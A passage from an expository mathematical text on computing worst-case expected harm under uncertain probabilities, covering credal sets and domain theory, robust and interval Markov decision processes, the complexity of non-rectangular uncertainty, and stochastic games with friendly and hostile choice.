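$$f\mapsto\max_i\sum_j a_{ij}f(x_{ij}),$$

where the sums and the maximum are finite. If the valuations have mass exactly one, the theorem also assumes a least element. Infima have the same kind of approximation with a minimum. For an infinite log, a computation can therefore produce increasing lower bounds on worst-case expected harm from finitely many finite logs at a time. These bounds can refute a claimed limit on harm, but no finite number of them can prove it.

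### What the 2025 revision corrected

Goubault-Larrecq announced the isomorphism result in 2008, with a proof limited to continuous dcpos, and published more general theorems in 2017 in *Mathematical Structures in Computer Science*. The revision dated 22 September 2025 repairs Lemma 3.4, whose original proof was wrong. The lemma, which concerns suprema, states that if $F(h_0)>r$, there is a continuous linear functional $G\le F$ with $G(h_0)>r$, and that $G$ can satisfy the same restriction on mass as $F$. The original assumption, that $\mathcal{L}X$ is locally convex, still suffices when the mass is unrestricted or at most one. The repair concerns valuations of mass exactly one.

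The mass of $G$ must be exactly one, but $G\le F$ only ensures that it is at most one. If the space has a least element, any missing mass can be put there, but other spaces may have no suitable point. The new proof constructs a convex open set inside $\{h:F(h)>1\}$ that contains $h_0/r$ and every constant greater than 1. This set defines a continuous superlinear functional $q\le F$ with $q(1)\ge 1$. The sandwich theorem then gives a $G$ with $q\le G\le F$, so the mass of $G$ is exactly one.

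To construct the open set, the revision requires one of three conditions:

- $X$ is compact and $\mathcal{L}X$ is locally convex.
- $\mathcal{L}X$ is a sober, locally convex topological cone in which every point has arbitrarily small convex compact neighbourhoods.
- $X$ is a countable intersection of open subsets of a locally compact sober space.

The extra conditions also apply to the retraction and isomorphism theorems for suprema. The theorems for infima did not use the lemma, and those for pairs already assumed compactness when the mass is exactly one. Goubault-Larrecq has no counterexample to the original statement, so the new conditions may be unnecessary. He also checked the 17 papers citing the 2017 article that Google Scholar listed on 1 November 2024. He found no published result that was affected, but he had to correct one section of one of his own preprints.

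### Credal sets as a domain

Domain theory can also describe how a credal set becomes more precise as information arrives. Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, take a compact metric space $X$ and order the non-empty compact sets of distributions on it by reverse inclusion, so smaller sets contain more information. The single distributions are the maximal elements. The convex sets form their own domain, and convex polytopes are its finite approximations. For a polytope, the lower probability of an open event is the minimum of the event's probabilities under the distributions at the corners.

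Edalat and colleagues allow the event to be imprecise as well. They describe it by two disjoint open sets, $O_1$ where it certainly holds and $O_2$ where it certainly does not. A credal set $\mathcal{M}$ then gives the interval

$$\Big[\inf_{p\in\mathcal{M}}p(O_1),\ 1-\inf_{p\in\mathcal{M}}p(O_2)\Big].$$

In one example, a value between 0 and 1 is certainly critical if it lies between 0.8 and 0.85, and certainly not critical if it is below 0.7 or above 0.95. Under the uniform distribution, the probability of a critical value lies between 0.05 and $1-0.75=0.25$. Suppose the credal set also contains the distribution with density $2x$ and all mixtures of the two. The second distribution gives probability 0.0825 to the certainly critical values and 0.5875 to the certainly non-critical ones, so the upper bound rises to $1-0.5875=0.4125$ and the interval widens to $[0.05,\,0.4125]$.

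The map from credal sets and events to intervals is Scott-continuous, so better information about the distribution or the event can only narrow the interval, and successive approximations converge to the interval for their limit. If $O_1$ and $O_2$ together have probability one under every member of the set, the endpoints of the interval are the lower and upper probabilities of $O_1$.

This map, unlike Goubault-Larrecq's map $r$, does not determine the credal set. The earlier hexagon and triangle of distributions give every event the same interval but have different worst-case expectations, so bounding expected harm still requires the functional on all of $\mathcal{L}X$.

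## How are worst-case bounds computed when transition probabilities are uncertain?

The backward calculation for programs also works on a table of states and transition probabilities, which is how engineers usually describe a system that changes at random. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has finitely many states and actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state-action pair. A policy determines the actions, and each step may cause harm.

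Transition probabilities are usually rough estimates from data or expert judgement. An interval MDP therefore sets a lower and an upper limit on each transition's probability. A convex MDP is more general, with a credal set of next-state distributions for each state and action. In both models, an adversary called "nature" picks the distributions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys such models under the name "robust MDPs".

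One way to get the intervals is to count transitions and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an observed frequency. For example, if a state has three possible successors and we have seen 1,000 transitions out of it, all three probabilities lie within 0.057 of their observed frequencies with 99 per cent confidence. A worst-case bound computed from the intervals holds whenever every interval contains the true probability, so we can be at least as confident in the bound as we are that all the intervals are correct.

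### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose the policy is fixed, so that each state $s$ has one credal set $\mathcal{M}_s$. Let $V(s)$ be the worst-case expected total harm from $s$ onwards. The robust Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=c(s)+\gamma\,\overline{E}_s(V),\qquad \overline{E}_s(V)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{M}_s}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s').$$

Here $c(s)$ is the harm in the current step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives harm $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$. If the process is certain to end, $\gamma$ can be 1. If $c(s)$ is a payoff instead of a harm, the maximum becomes a minimum. If a controller also chooses actions, the equation has a second optimisation over those actions.

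The inner step computes an upper expectation of the future harm $V$. The credal set affects the equation only through $\overline{E}_s$, so a solver needs only a routine for each state that takes $V$ and returns its upper expectation. The rest of the solver is the same whether the set is a box of intervals or a ball around an estimate. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that one can also replace a non-convex set with its convex hull here.

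### One step with intervals

Suppose a plant can move from its current state to a safe shutdown, to degraded operation or to failure. Failure has harm 1 and a safe shutdown has harm 0. A degraded plant fails with probability between 0.05 and 0.2 and otherwise shuts down safely, so its worst-case future harm is 0.2. The limits for the current state are as follows:

| Next state | Future harm | Lower limit | Upper limit | Worst-case probability |
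|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Degraded | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Safe shutdown | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

To find the worst distribution, start with every probability at its lower limit. These add up to 0.66, which leaves 0.34 to hand out. Give as much as possible to the most harmful successor, then to the next. Failure takes 0.09 and reaches its upper limit. Degraded operation takes the remaining 0.25 and reaches its limit too, so safe shutdown stays at 0.6. The worst-case expected harm is

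$$0.1\times 1+0.3\times 0.2+0.6\times 0=0.16.$$

No permitted distribution is worse, because the two harmful successors are already at their upper limits, so any change would move probability to the safe one. Filling the least harmful successors first gives the distribution for the lower expectation, with probabilities of 0.9 for safe shutdown, 0.09 for degraded operation and 0.01 for failure. The lower expectation is 0.028.

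With $m$ successors, sorting takes about $m\log m$ operations and assigning the probability takes about $m$. The order depends only on $V$, so a solver can sort all the states once per round and reuse that order for every update in the round. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013), an online reissue of a 1997 paper, uses this idea. Its algorithm ranks the states by their current estimated values, picks the worst MDP for that ranking, updates the estimates on that MDP and repeats.

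Suilen and colleagues give a similar algorithm for sets of distributions whose absolute differences from an estimated distribution sum to at most a fixed limit. Suppose the estimate is 0.8 for safe shutdown, 0.15 for degraded operation and 0.05 for failure, and the limit is 0.1. Moving probability 0.05 from one outcome to another reaches this limit, because one entry falls by 0.05 and the other rises by 0.05. The worst choice moves it from safe shutdown to failure, which raises the expected harm from 0.08 to 0.13.

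### Polytopes and the dual program

Sorting is enough for intervals, but a credal set may have other linear constraints, such as "failure is at most half as likely as degraded operation". Such a set is a polytope $\{p: Dp\le b\}$, where the rows of $D$ and $b$ include the requirements that probabilities be nonnegative and add up to one. Linear-programming duality turns the inner maximum into a minimum:

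$$\max\{p\cdot V: Dp\le b\}=\min\{b\cdot w: w\ge 0,\ D^{\top}w=V\}.$$

Each entry of $w$ is a weight on one constraint. Any permitted $w$ gives an upper bound of $w\cdot b$, since $p\cdot V=w\cdot Dp\le w\cdot b$ for every $p$ in the set. The smallest of these bounds equals the maximum of $p\cdot V$ over the set.

For intervals the dual has a simple form. Write $l_i$ and $u_i$ for the limits on the probability of successor $i$ and $V_i$ for its future harm. For any number $\lambda$,

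$$\overline{E}_s(V)\le\lambda+\sum_i\big[u_i\max(V_i-\lambda,0)-l_i\max(\lambda-V_i,0)\big].$$

This follows from writing $p\cdot V$ as $\lambda+\sum_i p_i(V_i-\lambda)$ and setting each $p_i$ to its upper limit for successors worse than $\lambda$ and to its lower limit for the others. In the plant example, $\lambda=0.2$ gives the exact worst case, $0.2+0.1\times 0.8-0.6\times 0.2=0.16$, while $\lambda=0.5$ gives a looser but still valid bound of 0.235.

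The dual also lets one solve the equation for all states at once. The worst-case values are the smallest $V$ with $V(s)\ge c(s)+\gamma\,p\cdot V$ for every state $s$ and every $p$ in $\mathcal{M}_s$, and any $V$ that meets these conditions is an inductive upper bound. The dual replaces the infinitely many conditions for each state with finitely many inequalities in $V$ and $w$. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, uses this to evaluate a fixed policy with one linear program. If the model has $n$ states and each polytope has at most $m$ rows, the program has at most $(m+1)n$ variables and $(2m+1)n$ constraints.

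The alternative is to list the corners of each polytope and write one inequality per corner, which soon becomes impractical. Take a state with 20 successors, each with a probability between 0.01 and 0.09. The polytope has 42 rows, two for each interval and two for the total. But it has 184,756 corners, because each corner puts 10 successors at their upper limit and the other 10 at their lower limit. With 1,000 such states, listing corners requires about 185 million inequalities, while Pérez's program has at most 43,000 variables and 85,000 constraints.

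### Repeating the step

Robust value iteration starts from any guess $V_0$ and applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation repeatedly. If $\gamma<1$, each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. This is a consequence of sublinearity, because for any two functions

$$\overline{E}_s(V)-\overline{E}_s(W)\le\overline{E}_s(V-W)\le\max|V-W|.$$

The error after $t$ rounds is at most $\gamma^t$ times the initial error. If $\gamma=0.9$ and each step causes harm between 0 and 1, the total discounted harm is at most 10, and 66 rounds starting from zero bring the error below 0.01.

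Grand-Clément also describes policy iteration for nature. It starts with a guessed distribution at each state, computes the resulting harm exactly by solving linear equations, then replaces each distribution with the worst one for the harm just found. Nature's problem is therefore an MDP whose actions are the members of the credal sets.

Without discounting, a solver that stops when the value changes little between iterations can stop too early. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.0001 in each round and otherwise keeps running, so it's certain to fail eventually. Starting from zero, the first iteration changes the value by only 0.0001. A solver that stops once changes fall below 0.001 would report an expected harm of 0.0001 instead of 1.

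A safer method keeps a lower and an upper value for each state and stops when they are close. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this for interval MDPs. It first finds the states whose value must be 0 or 1, then sets the lower value of every other state to 0 and the upper value to 1, and runs nature's best response separately on each. For the hazard loop in the section on programs, where the worst-case harm is about 0.1695, the gap between the two values after $n$ rounds is $0.882^n$, which drops below 0.001 after 56 rounds.

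If nature can set an exit's probability to zero, the upper value may never decrease, as happened when the adversary in the hazard loop could wait forever. Suilen and colleagues therefore require each transition in an interval MDP either to be impossible or to have a positive lower limit, so that nature can make an exit rare but cannot remove it. They note that methods from statistical model checking, which estimates a model's behaviour from samples, can avoid this requirement.

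### A coin with a fixed but unknown bias

The Bellman equation uses the worst-case transition distribution at each state separately. This is correct only if the true uncertainty is rectangular, meaning that the distribution at one state places no restriction on the distribution at another.

A coin lands heads with a fixed but unknown probability $\theta$ between 0.4 and 0.6. We toss it twice, and a harm of 1 occurs if it lands heads and then tails. The expected harm is $\theta(1-\theta)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $\theta=0.5$.

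Backward recursion instead gives $0.6\times 0.6=0.36$. After heads, the worst case for the second toss is tails with probability 0.6, so the future harm is 0.6. Before the first toss, the worst case is heads with probability 0.6. The value 0.36 is the correct worst case for a coin whose bias may change between tosses, but the fixed coin cannot have $\theta=0.6$ on the first toss and $\theta=0.4$ on the second.

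The recursion is still sound for the fixed coin, because letting the bias change only enlarges the set of distributions. But the bound is loose. If the limit on expected harm is 0.3, the recursion fails to prove that the coin meets it, even though it does. The bound gets looser as the number of tosses grows. For ten pairs of tosses that must all come out heads then tails, the recursion overestimates the probability by a factor of $1.44^{10}$, or about 38.

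The fixed coin does have an upper expectation, a functional on the four possible results of two tosses, and it gives 0.25. The recursion leaves out the link between the tosses because it uses a separate functional for each toss.

As with programs, the recursion lets nature react to what has happened. Suppose harm occurs if the two tosses match. A fixed coin matches with probability at most $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, and choosing a different bias for each toss in advance does not raise this maximum. If nature sees the first result, it can set the second bias to favour the side that came up first. This raises the probability to 0.6, which is the value that backward recursion returns. Grand-Clément proves that, in general, if nature picks again at every step after seeing the current state, the worst case for a fixed policy is that of the smallest rectangular set containing the original one.

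Splitting the range of the bias can tighten the bound. For heads then tails, the recursion gives $0.5\times 0.6=0.3$ both when $\theta$ is between 0.4 and 0.5 and when it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The coin's fixed bias lies in one of these ranges, so 0.3 is a valid bound, which just meets the limit. Splitting the range into four equal pieces gives 0.275. Parameter lifting, one of the methods that Suilen and colleagues list for models with shared parameters, works similarly. However, the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of unknown parameters.

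### When do the nested and the one-shot worst case agree?

They agree for every harm function if the uncertainty is rectangular, even if the process visits a state many times and nature must use the same distribution on each visit. The worst distribution at a state depends only on $V$, which is the same on every visit, so nature gains nothing from changing its choice. Suilen and colleagues credit this result to Garud Iyengar. The result doesn't cover the two tosses because the model needs different states before the first toss and after heads, and one bias governs both.

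The two calculations also agree without rectangularity for harm functions where a single member of the set is worst at every state. For example, if harm occurs when the coin lands heads twice, $\theta=0.6$ is worst at both tosses, and both calculations give 0.36.

Grand-Clément shows that when the policy is also optimized, the recursion gives the correct optimal value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors exactly when the convex hull of the uncertainty set is rectangular across states. To see why the hull must be rectangular, suppose the recursion is always correct. Then for every linear function of the transition probabilities, some member of the set is worst at every state simultaneously. The hull therefore has the same worst case for each linear function as the rectangular set built from its parts at each state. Since these worst cases determine a closed convex set,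 the two sets are equal.

### Why linked uncertainty is hard

If the uncertainty is not rectangular, computing the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, even when the policy is fixed and the uncertainty set is a convex polytope. An algorithm that always did so in polynomial time (time bounded by a power of the input's size) would also solve a large class of problems for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Wiesemann and co-authors proved this hardness result in 2013. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their proof as a reduction from integer feasibility, the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy given constraints.

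Grand-Clément gives another proof, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors. The states are $n$ towns, and transitions follow roads between them. The process starts in a home town and earns a payoff of 1 whenever it is there. Nature minimizes this payoff by keeping the process away from home. One constraint links the towns, requiring the transition probabilities into each town to add up to one, just like those out of it. This keeps the average time between visits home at $n$ steps or fewer. Because of discounting, any randomness in that time raises the payoff, so the payoff is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. Nature attains this value only if the process comes home after exactly $n$ steps every time, which requires a round trip that visits every town once. Deciding whether a road network has such a trip is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is well known to be hard.

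Settling for an approximation doesn't help much. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) notes that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can reach error $\epsilon$ in time polynomial in the input size and $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Enlarging the set to a rectangular one always gives a valid bound, but that bound may be as loose as the 0.36 for the coin.

Worst-case bounds are easier to compute for some linked sets. In the sets of *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), every transition distribution is a known mixture of $r$ unknown distributions that vary independently. Evaluating a policy then becomes an MDP with $r$ states in which the adversary chooses the actions, so value iteration applies. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats sets that limit the overall distance between the transition probabilities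 and an estimate. These sets are also linked, because a large error at one state leaves less room for error at another. The paper argues that the general hardness result does not apply to them, and derives a dual formulation for evaluating policies.

The problem can become hard again when the cost function is also uncertain. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) considers transition sets that are rectangular across states and actions, with a finite list of possible cost functions that is not rectangular. Finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is then NP-hard for every $\varepsilon$ below $\gamma^2/(2(2-\gamma))$, which is about 0.37 when $\gamma=0.9$. So letting the transition probabilities vary independently isn't enough to make the problem tractable if the costs in different states are tied together.

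### Complexity and tools for rectangular models

For rectangular models, Alberto Puggelli and co-authors showed in 2013 that PCTL properties of convex MDPs can be checked in polynomial time. PCTL is a logic for requirements such as "with probability at least 0.99, the plant shuts down without a failure". Their method replaces the inner optimisation with its dual. In *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs*, Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál (2014) later shrank such models by merging states that behave alike. Their algorithms take time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the amount of uncertain branching, which their case study suggests can be small in practice.

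Convexity still matters when the uncertainty is rectangular. The recursion remains correct for non-convex sets, but its inner step may be a hard optimisation problem. This is why Suilen and colleagues list policy evaluation as solvable in polynomial time for convex rectangular sets and NP-hard for non-convex ones.

Pérez's linear program evaluates a fixed policy exactly in polynomial time when the sets are polytopes given by inequalities and are independent across states and actions. Earlier polynomial-time results for general polytopes gave approximations and treated the accuracy and the discount factor as constants. Deciding whether any policy meets a given target is harder, but Pérez shows that it is in NP, because one can guess a policy and check it in polynomial time. If the uncertainty is independent across states but not across the actions within a state, the best policy may need to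 randomise, and Pérez's upper bound rises to PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A polynomial-time algorithm for either version would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs, in polynomial time. Whether that is possible is a long-standing open question. If the discount factor is fixed, however, robust policy iteration finds the best policy in polynomial time when the sets are independent across states and actions.

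Existing software mostly supports interval MDPs. According to Suilen and colleagues, the model checkers PRISM and Storm both handle basic interval models, with PRISM slightly ahead on these and Storm ahead on models with shared parameters. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) includes interval MDPs in its tutorial on Storm's Python interface. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) presents a Julia package that runs value iteration on several processor cores or on a graphics card. The inner steps can run in parallel because, within one round, each state's step is independent of the others. Mathiesen and colleagues report that the package uses substantially less time and memory than existing tools on their own examples.

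A model with a million states and ten successors per state has ten million intervals, so the 66 rounds needed in the discounted example require processing 660 million intervals and sorting the states once per round. The running time depends on the tool, and few comparisons exist. In 2024, Suilen and colleagues asked for a common set of benchmark models. They also reported that researchers seem to prefer robust policy iteration to value iteration because it solves fewer inner problems, but they knew of no extensive experiment that confirmed the advantage.

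## What changes when some choices are friendly and others hostile?

To find the best policy in a robust Markov decision process, a controller minimises harm over actions while nature maximises it over distributions. The functional that combines the two is in general neither an upper nor a lower expectation.

Suppose a controller runs a plant in mode A or mode B, and an adversary who sees the mode then decides how the run ends. Under mode A it ends in state 1 or 2, and under mode B in state 3 or 4. If $f$ gives the harm in each state, the controller can hold the harm to

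$$F(f)=\min\{\max(f_1,f_2),\ \max(f_3,f_4)\}.$$

Let $(1,1,0,0)$ be the harm from fires, which happen only in mode A, and $(0,0,1,1)$ the harm from leaks, which happen only in mode B. The controller can avoid either one, so $F$ is 0 for each. But their sum is 1 in every state, so $F$ of the sum is 1, and $F$ is not subadditive. For the harms $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$, the adversary can cause either one in either mode, so $F$ is 1 for each. Their sum is also 1 in every state, so $F$ of the sum is 1, which is less than the sum of the separate values, 2. So $F$ is not superadditive either.

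When subadditivity fails, a safety argument can't bound the total harm by adding separate bounds on two harms. Here the two bounds of 0 rely on different modes, and the controller can run only one of them.

### What survives

$F$ still has three useful properties:

- If $f\le g$ in every state, then $F(f)\le F(g)$.
- $F(\lambda f)=\lambda F(f)$ for $\lambda\ge 0$.
- $F(f+c)=F(f)+c$ for every constant $c$.

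Every ordinary expectation has these properties, and taking minima and maxima preserves them. For upper expectations, the third property follows from subadditivity and $\overline{E}(c)=c$. Without subadditivity, we have to require it separately. For example, on two states, let $G(f)$ be $\sqrt{f_1f_2}$ if both values are positive, $-\sqrt{f_1f_2}$ if both are negative, and 0 otherwise. $G$ is monotone, respects scaling and satisfies $G(c)=c$ for every constant $c$. But $G(0,3)=0$ and $G(1,4)=2$, so adding 1 to the function adds 2 to its value.

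### A family of credal sets

In the plant example, choosing a mode amounts to choosing a credal set, either all distributions on states 1 and 2 or all distributions on states 3 and 4. The adversary then picks a distribution from that set. In general, the controller has a family $\mathcal{F}$ of credal sets, and

$$F(f)=\min_{\mathcal{M}\in\mathcal{F}}\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{M}}\ p\cdot f.$$

On a finite state space, every functional with the three properties has this form. To prove it, let $\mathcal{M}_g=\{p: p\cdot g\le F(g)\}$ for each function $g$. This is a credal set, and it is non-empty because $F(g)$ lies between the smallest and largest values of $g$. The largest expectation of $f$ over $\mathcal{M}_f$ is exactly $F(f)$. It remains to show that no other $\mathcal{M}_g$ gives a smaller value, which means finding a $p$ with $p\cdot g\le F(g)$ and $p\cdot f\ge F(f)$. If there were no such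 $p$, a line would separate the points $(p\cdot g,\,p\cdot f)$ from the region where both inequalities hold. This would give $a,b\ge 0$ and $\varepsilon>0$ with

$$b\,(f-F(f))+\varepsilon\ \le\ a\,(g-F(g))\quad\text{in every state}.$$

Applying $F$ to both sides gives $\varepsilon\le 0$, a contradiction.

Different families of credal sets can give the same functional $F$. Adding a credal set that contains one already in the family doesn't change $F$, and neither does adding a mixture of two members, because the average of two upper expectations is never below the smaller one. But $F$ determines the largest such family, which consists of all credal sets whose upper expectation is at least $F$ for every function. One credal set is enough exactly when $F$ is subadditive.

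The functional $-F(-f)$ has the same three properties, so $F$ is also a maximum of lower expectations. In the plant example,

$$F(f)=\max\{\min(f_1,f_3),\ \min(f_1,f_4),\ \min(f_2,f_3),\ \min(f_2,f_4)\}.$$

Here the adversary moves first, but commits to a plan with one response for each mode. The controller sees the plan and picks the better mode. In domain theory, where functions have no negatives, *De Groot Duality and Models of Choice* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2009) introduces a duality that swaps angelic and demonic choice and leaves probabilistic choice unchanged.

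### Programs with both kinds of choice

Expectation transformers no longer satisfy the same inequality when programs contain both kinds of choice. McIver and Morgan (2001) study three nested classes of transformers in *Demonic, angelic and unbounded probabilistic choices in sequential programs*. The smallest class allows only random steps, the next adds demonic choice, and the largest adds angelic choice. They show how to construct each class from the one before, give healthiness conditions for each, and extend the results to infinite state spaces.

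Here $f$ is a payoff, so the angel maximises and the demon minimises. Transformers for programs with only random steps are additive. With demonic choice they are still superadditive, but adding angelic choice means even superadditivity can fail. Cock therefore bases his machine-checked theory on monotonicity, scaling and feasibility, which demonic and angelic programs share.

The inequality $\varphi(f)\ominus c\le\varphi(f\ominus c)$ also continues to hold, because if two functionals satisfy it, so do their maximum and their minimum. With subdistributions in place of distributions, the separation argument above shows that, on a finite state space, every functional on nonnegative functions that is monotone, respects scaling and satisfies this inequality is a maximum of demonic ones.

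Ying proves a related normal form, in which every monotone transformer that respects scaling is an angelic update composed with a demonic one. His updates multiply or divide the payoff in each final state by a weight that need not be a probability.

### Who moves first

Suppose one of two pumps is faulty, and running the faulty one causes harm 1. The controller runs pump 1 with probability $x$, and an adversary puts the fault in pump 1 with probability $\theta$. The expected harm is $x\theta+(1-x)(1-\theta)$. Whoever moves first commits to a probability that the other player sees, but neither player sees the result of the other's random draw.

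| Controller may randomise | Adversary may randomise | Harm if controller moves first | Harm if adversary moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| yes | no | 1/2 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Moving second never hurts a player, because the second mover can always ignore what the first one did. The order makes no difference if both players choose from compact convex sets and the expected harm is linear in each choice separately (von Neumann's minimax theorem). Only the last row of the table meets these conditions.

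A credal set is convex, so it meets the condition on the adversary's side. Randomising makes the controller's set of options convex too, but this helps only if the adversary cannot see the result of the draw. If the adversary sees which pump is running before placing the fault, it always causes harm 1.

Robust Markov decision processes have the same two versions. Grand-Clément shows that if the uncertainty is independent across states and actions, the model is a game in which the players take turns and the adversary sees the action. If it is independent only across states, the players move simultaneously. The pumps are of the second kind, since the fault probabilities $\theta$ and $1-\theta$ belong to different actions but depend on each other.

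In a game, the adversary does not need to randomise over the members of a credal set. The expected harm is linear in the distribution, so the average of the randomly chosen distributions does the same expected harm, and this average belongs to the set because the set is convex.

### The quantitative mu-calculus

The quantitative mu-calculus is a logic for describing games in which the players move repeatedly. Its formulas stand for functions from states to numbers between 0 and 1. Morgan and McIver (1999), in *An expectation-transformer model for probabilistic temporal logic*, developed a version for random and demonic steps. For example, they prove that a random walker returns to the start with probability at least $1-\sqrt5/3$, or about 0.25, if its probabilities of stepping left and right are known only to be at least 1/3 each.

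Formulas in the full logic, qMμ, combine given functions using random transitions, minima, maxima, conditions on the state, and least and greatest fixed points ($\mu$ and $\nu$). One can evaluate a formula numerically, as with the loop rule for programs. McIver and Morgan, in *Results on the quantitative μ-calculus qMμ*, also interpret a formula as a game between two players, Max and Min.

A position in the game is a formula together with a state. At a maximum, Max chooses which part of the formula to continue with, and at a minimum, Min chooses. At a transition, the next state is drawn at random. When play reaches a given function, the game ends, and its outcome is that function's value in the current state. A fixed point sends play back to an earlier part of the formula, so play can go on forever. The outcome of an endless play is 0 if it keeps returning to a least fixed point, and 1 if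 it keeps returning to a greatest one. If the numbers measure harm, the controller is Min, and endless plays are harmless under $\mu$ but have the maximum harm under $\nu$.

McIver and Morgan prove that on a finite state space the game's value equals the numerical value of the formula. The game's value is the same whichever player announces a strategy first, and both players have optimal strategies that don't depend on earlier moves.

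Their main example is an investor who may reserve shares at the start of any month and sells them a month later. If the investor waits, the market may bar him from reserving in the next month, but not for two months in a row. The share value $v$ moves randomly between 0 and 10 dollars, under a cap that gradually falls. Writing $m(f)$ for the expected value of $f$ after one month, the formula is

$$\mu X.\ \ m(v)\ \sqcup\ m\big(X\sqcap m(X)\big).$$

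The investor chooses at $\sqcup$ between reserving now and waiting, and the market chooses at $\sqcap$ between letting him act and making him wait another month. Suppose the cap starts at 10 dollars, the share starts at 6 dollars, and the share is equally likely to rise or fall in the first month. Reserving at once is then optimal, with an expected sale value of 6.00 dollars. The plausible strategy of waiting until the share value meets the cap guarantees only 4.16 dollars.

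The game also gives a meaning to "eventually $A$", the formula $\mu X.\,A\sqcup\circ X$, when $A$ is a number instead of an event. Here $\circ X$ is the guaranteed expected value of $X$ after one step. In *Almost-certain eventualities and abstract probabilities in the quantitative temporal logic qTL*, McIver and Morgan (2002) interpret the formula as the best expected value of $A$ that a player can get by deciding in each state whether to stop or continue, with a value of 0 if the player never stops.

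### Shapley's games

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In each state both players choose actions at the same time. Their choices determine the harm $c(s,a,b)$ for that step and the probabilities $q(s'\mid s,a,b)$ of the next state. Shapley proved that the discounted game has a value from every state, and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, though these may need to randomise. The values are the unique solution of

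$$V(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{\tau}\sum_{a,b}\pi(a)\,\tau(b)\Big[c(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $\pi$ and $\tau$ are distributions over the two players' actions.

Robust value iteration still converges. The earlier proof used sublinearity, but the properties that $F$ keeps are enough. Any two functions satisfy $V\le W+\max|V-W|$. The right-hand side of the equation is monotone, and adding a constant $k$ to $V$ raises it by $\gamma k$. Each iteration therefore multiplies the largest difference between two functions by at most $\gamma$. Park induction also remains valid because it requires only monotonicity.

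The value of such a game can be irrational even if all its data are rational. Suppose the pump game can continue from day to day, with a discount factor of 1/2. Running the faulty pump causes harm 1 and ends the game. If the fault is in pump 1 and the controller runs pump 2, the crew finds the fault and the game ends safely. If the fault is in pump 2 and the controller runs pump 1, the same game starts again the next day. Let $V$ be the value of the game. If the controller runs pump 1 with probability $x$, the expected harm is $x$ when the fault is in pump 1 and $xV/2+1-x$ when it is in pump 2. The best $x$ makes these equal, so $V=x$ and $V=V^2/2+1-V$, which gives $V=2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.586.

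### How hard is it to solve a game?

In Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, the players take turns instead of moving simultaneously. The game is played on a graph where one of the players or chance controls each position. One player tries to maximize the probability of reaching a target, and the other tries to minimize it. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) notes that the values of these games are rational, and that Condon showed that deciding whether a value exceeds 1/2 is in both NP and coNP. Either answer therefore has a short proof that is easy to check. Suppose the target is an accident that a controller tries to prevent and an adversary tries to cause. A good strategy for the controller proves that the accident's probability is at most 1/2, and a good strategy for the adversary can prove that it is higher. Either strategy can be checked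 by fixing that player's moves and solving the Markov decision process that remains.

*The Complexity of Simple Stochastic Games* (2007) gives a proof based on guessing the values instead. It adds a tiny probability of stopping at each step, so that only one list of values solves the one-step equations. One can then guess the list and check it. *A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games* (2011) uses this uniqueness to place the problem in the smaller class UP ∩ coUP, where each answer has exactly one accepted proof.

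Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is a long-standing open question. *Unique End of Potential Line* (2018) describes a chain of polynomial-time reductions from parity games to mean-payoff games, then to discounted games, then to simple stochastic games. Parity games have quasi-polynomial algorithms, which are only slightly slower than polynomial ones. The best algorithms the paper lists for the other three are randomized and take subexponential time.

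### Robust decision processes as games

Grand-Clément writes that Satia and Lave noticed the link between stochastic games and robust Markov decision processes in 1973, in the first paper on the robust models. Splitting each step into two moves turns a robust model with independent uncertainty across states and actions into a turn-based game. The controller picks an action, then the adversary picks a distribution from the credal set for that state and action. A discount factor of $\gamma$ per step becomes $\sqrt\gamma$ per move.

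A game can also be converted into a robust model. Each of the adversary's positions becomes a state with one action, whose credal set contains every distribution over the possible next positions. The worst distribution puts all its probability on the worst next position, which is the one the adversary would choose. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) gives a reduction of this kind to models that limit how far each transition probability can be from an estimate.

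These translations let researchers transfer results between the fields. Game theorists have studied the long-run average payoff since the late 1950s, but researchers have only recently studied it in robust models. Grand-Clément uses the game theorists' results to show that some optimal policy for the long-run average always takes the same action in the same state, provided the uncertainty is independent across states and actions and the set of possible transition probabilities is finite. *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (2023) handles uncertainty sets that are polytopes by giving the adversary one move per corner. The reduction takes time linear in the number of corners, which can be very large.

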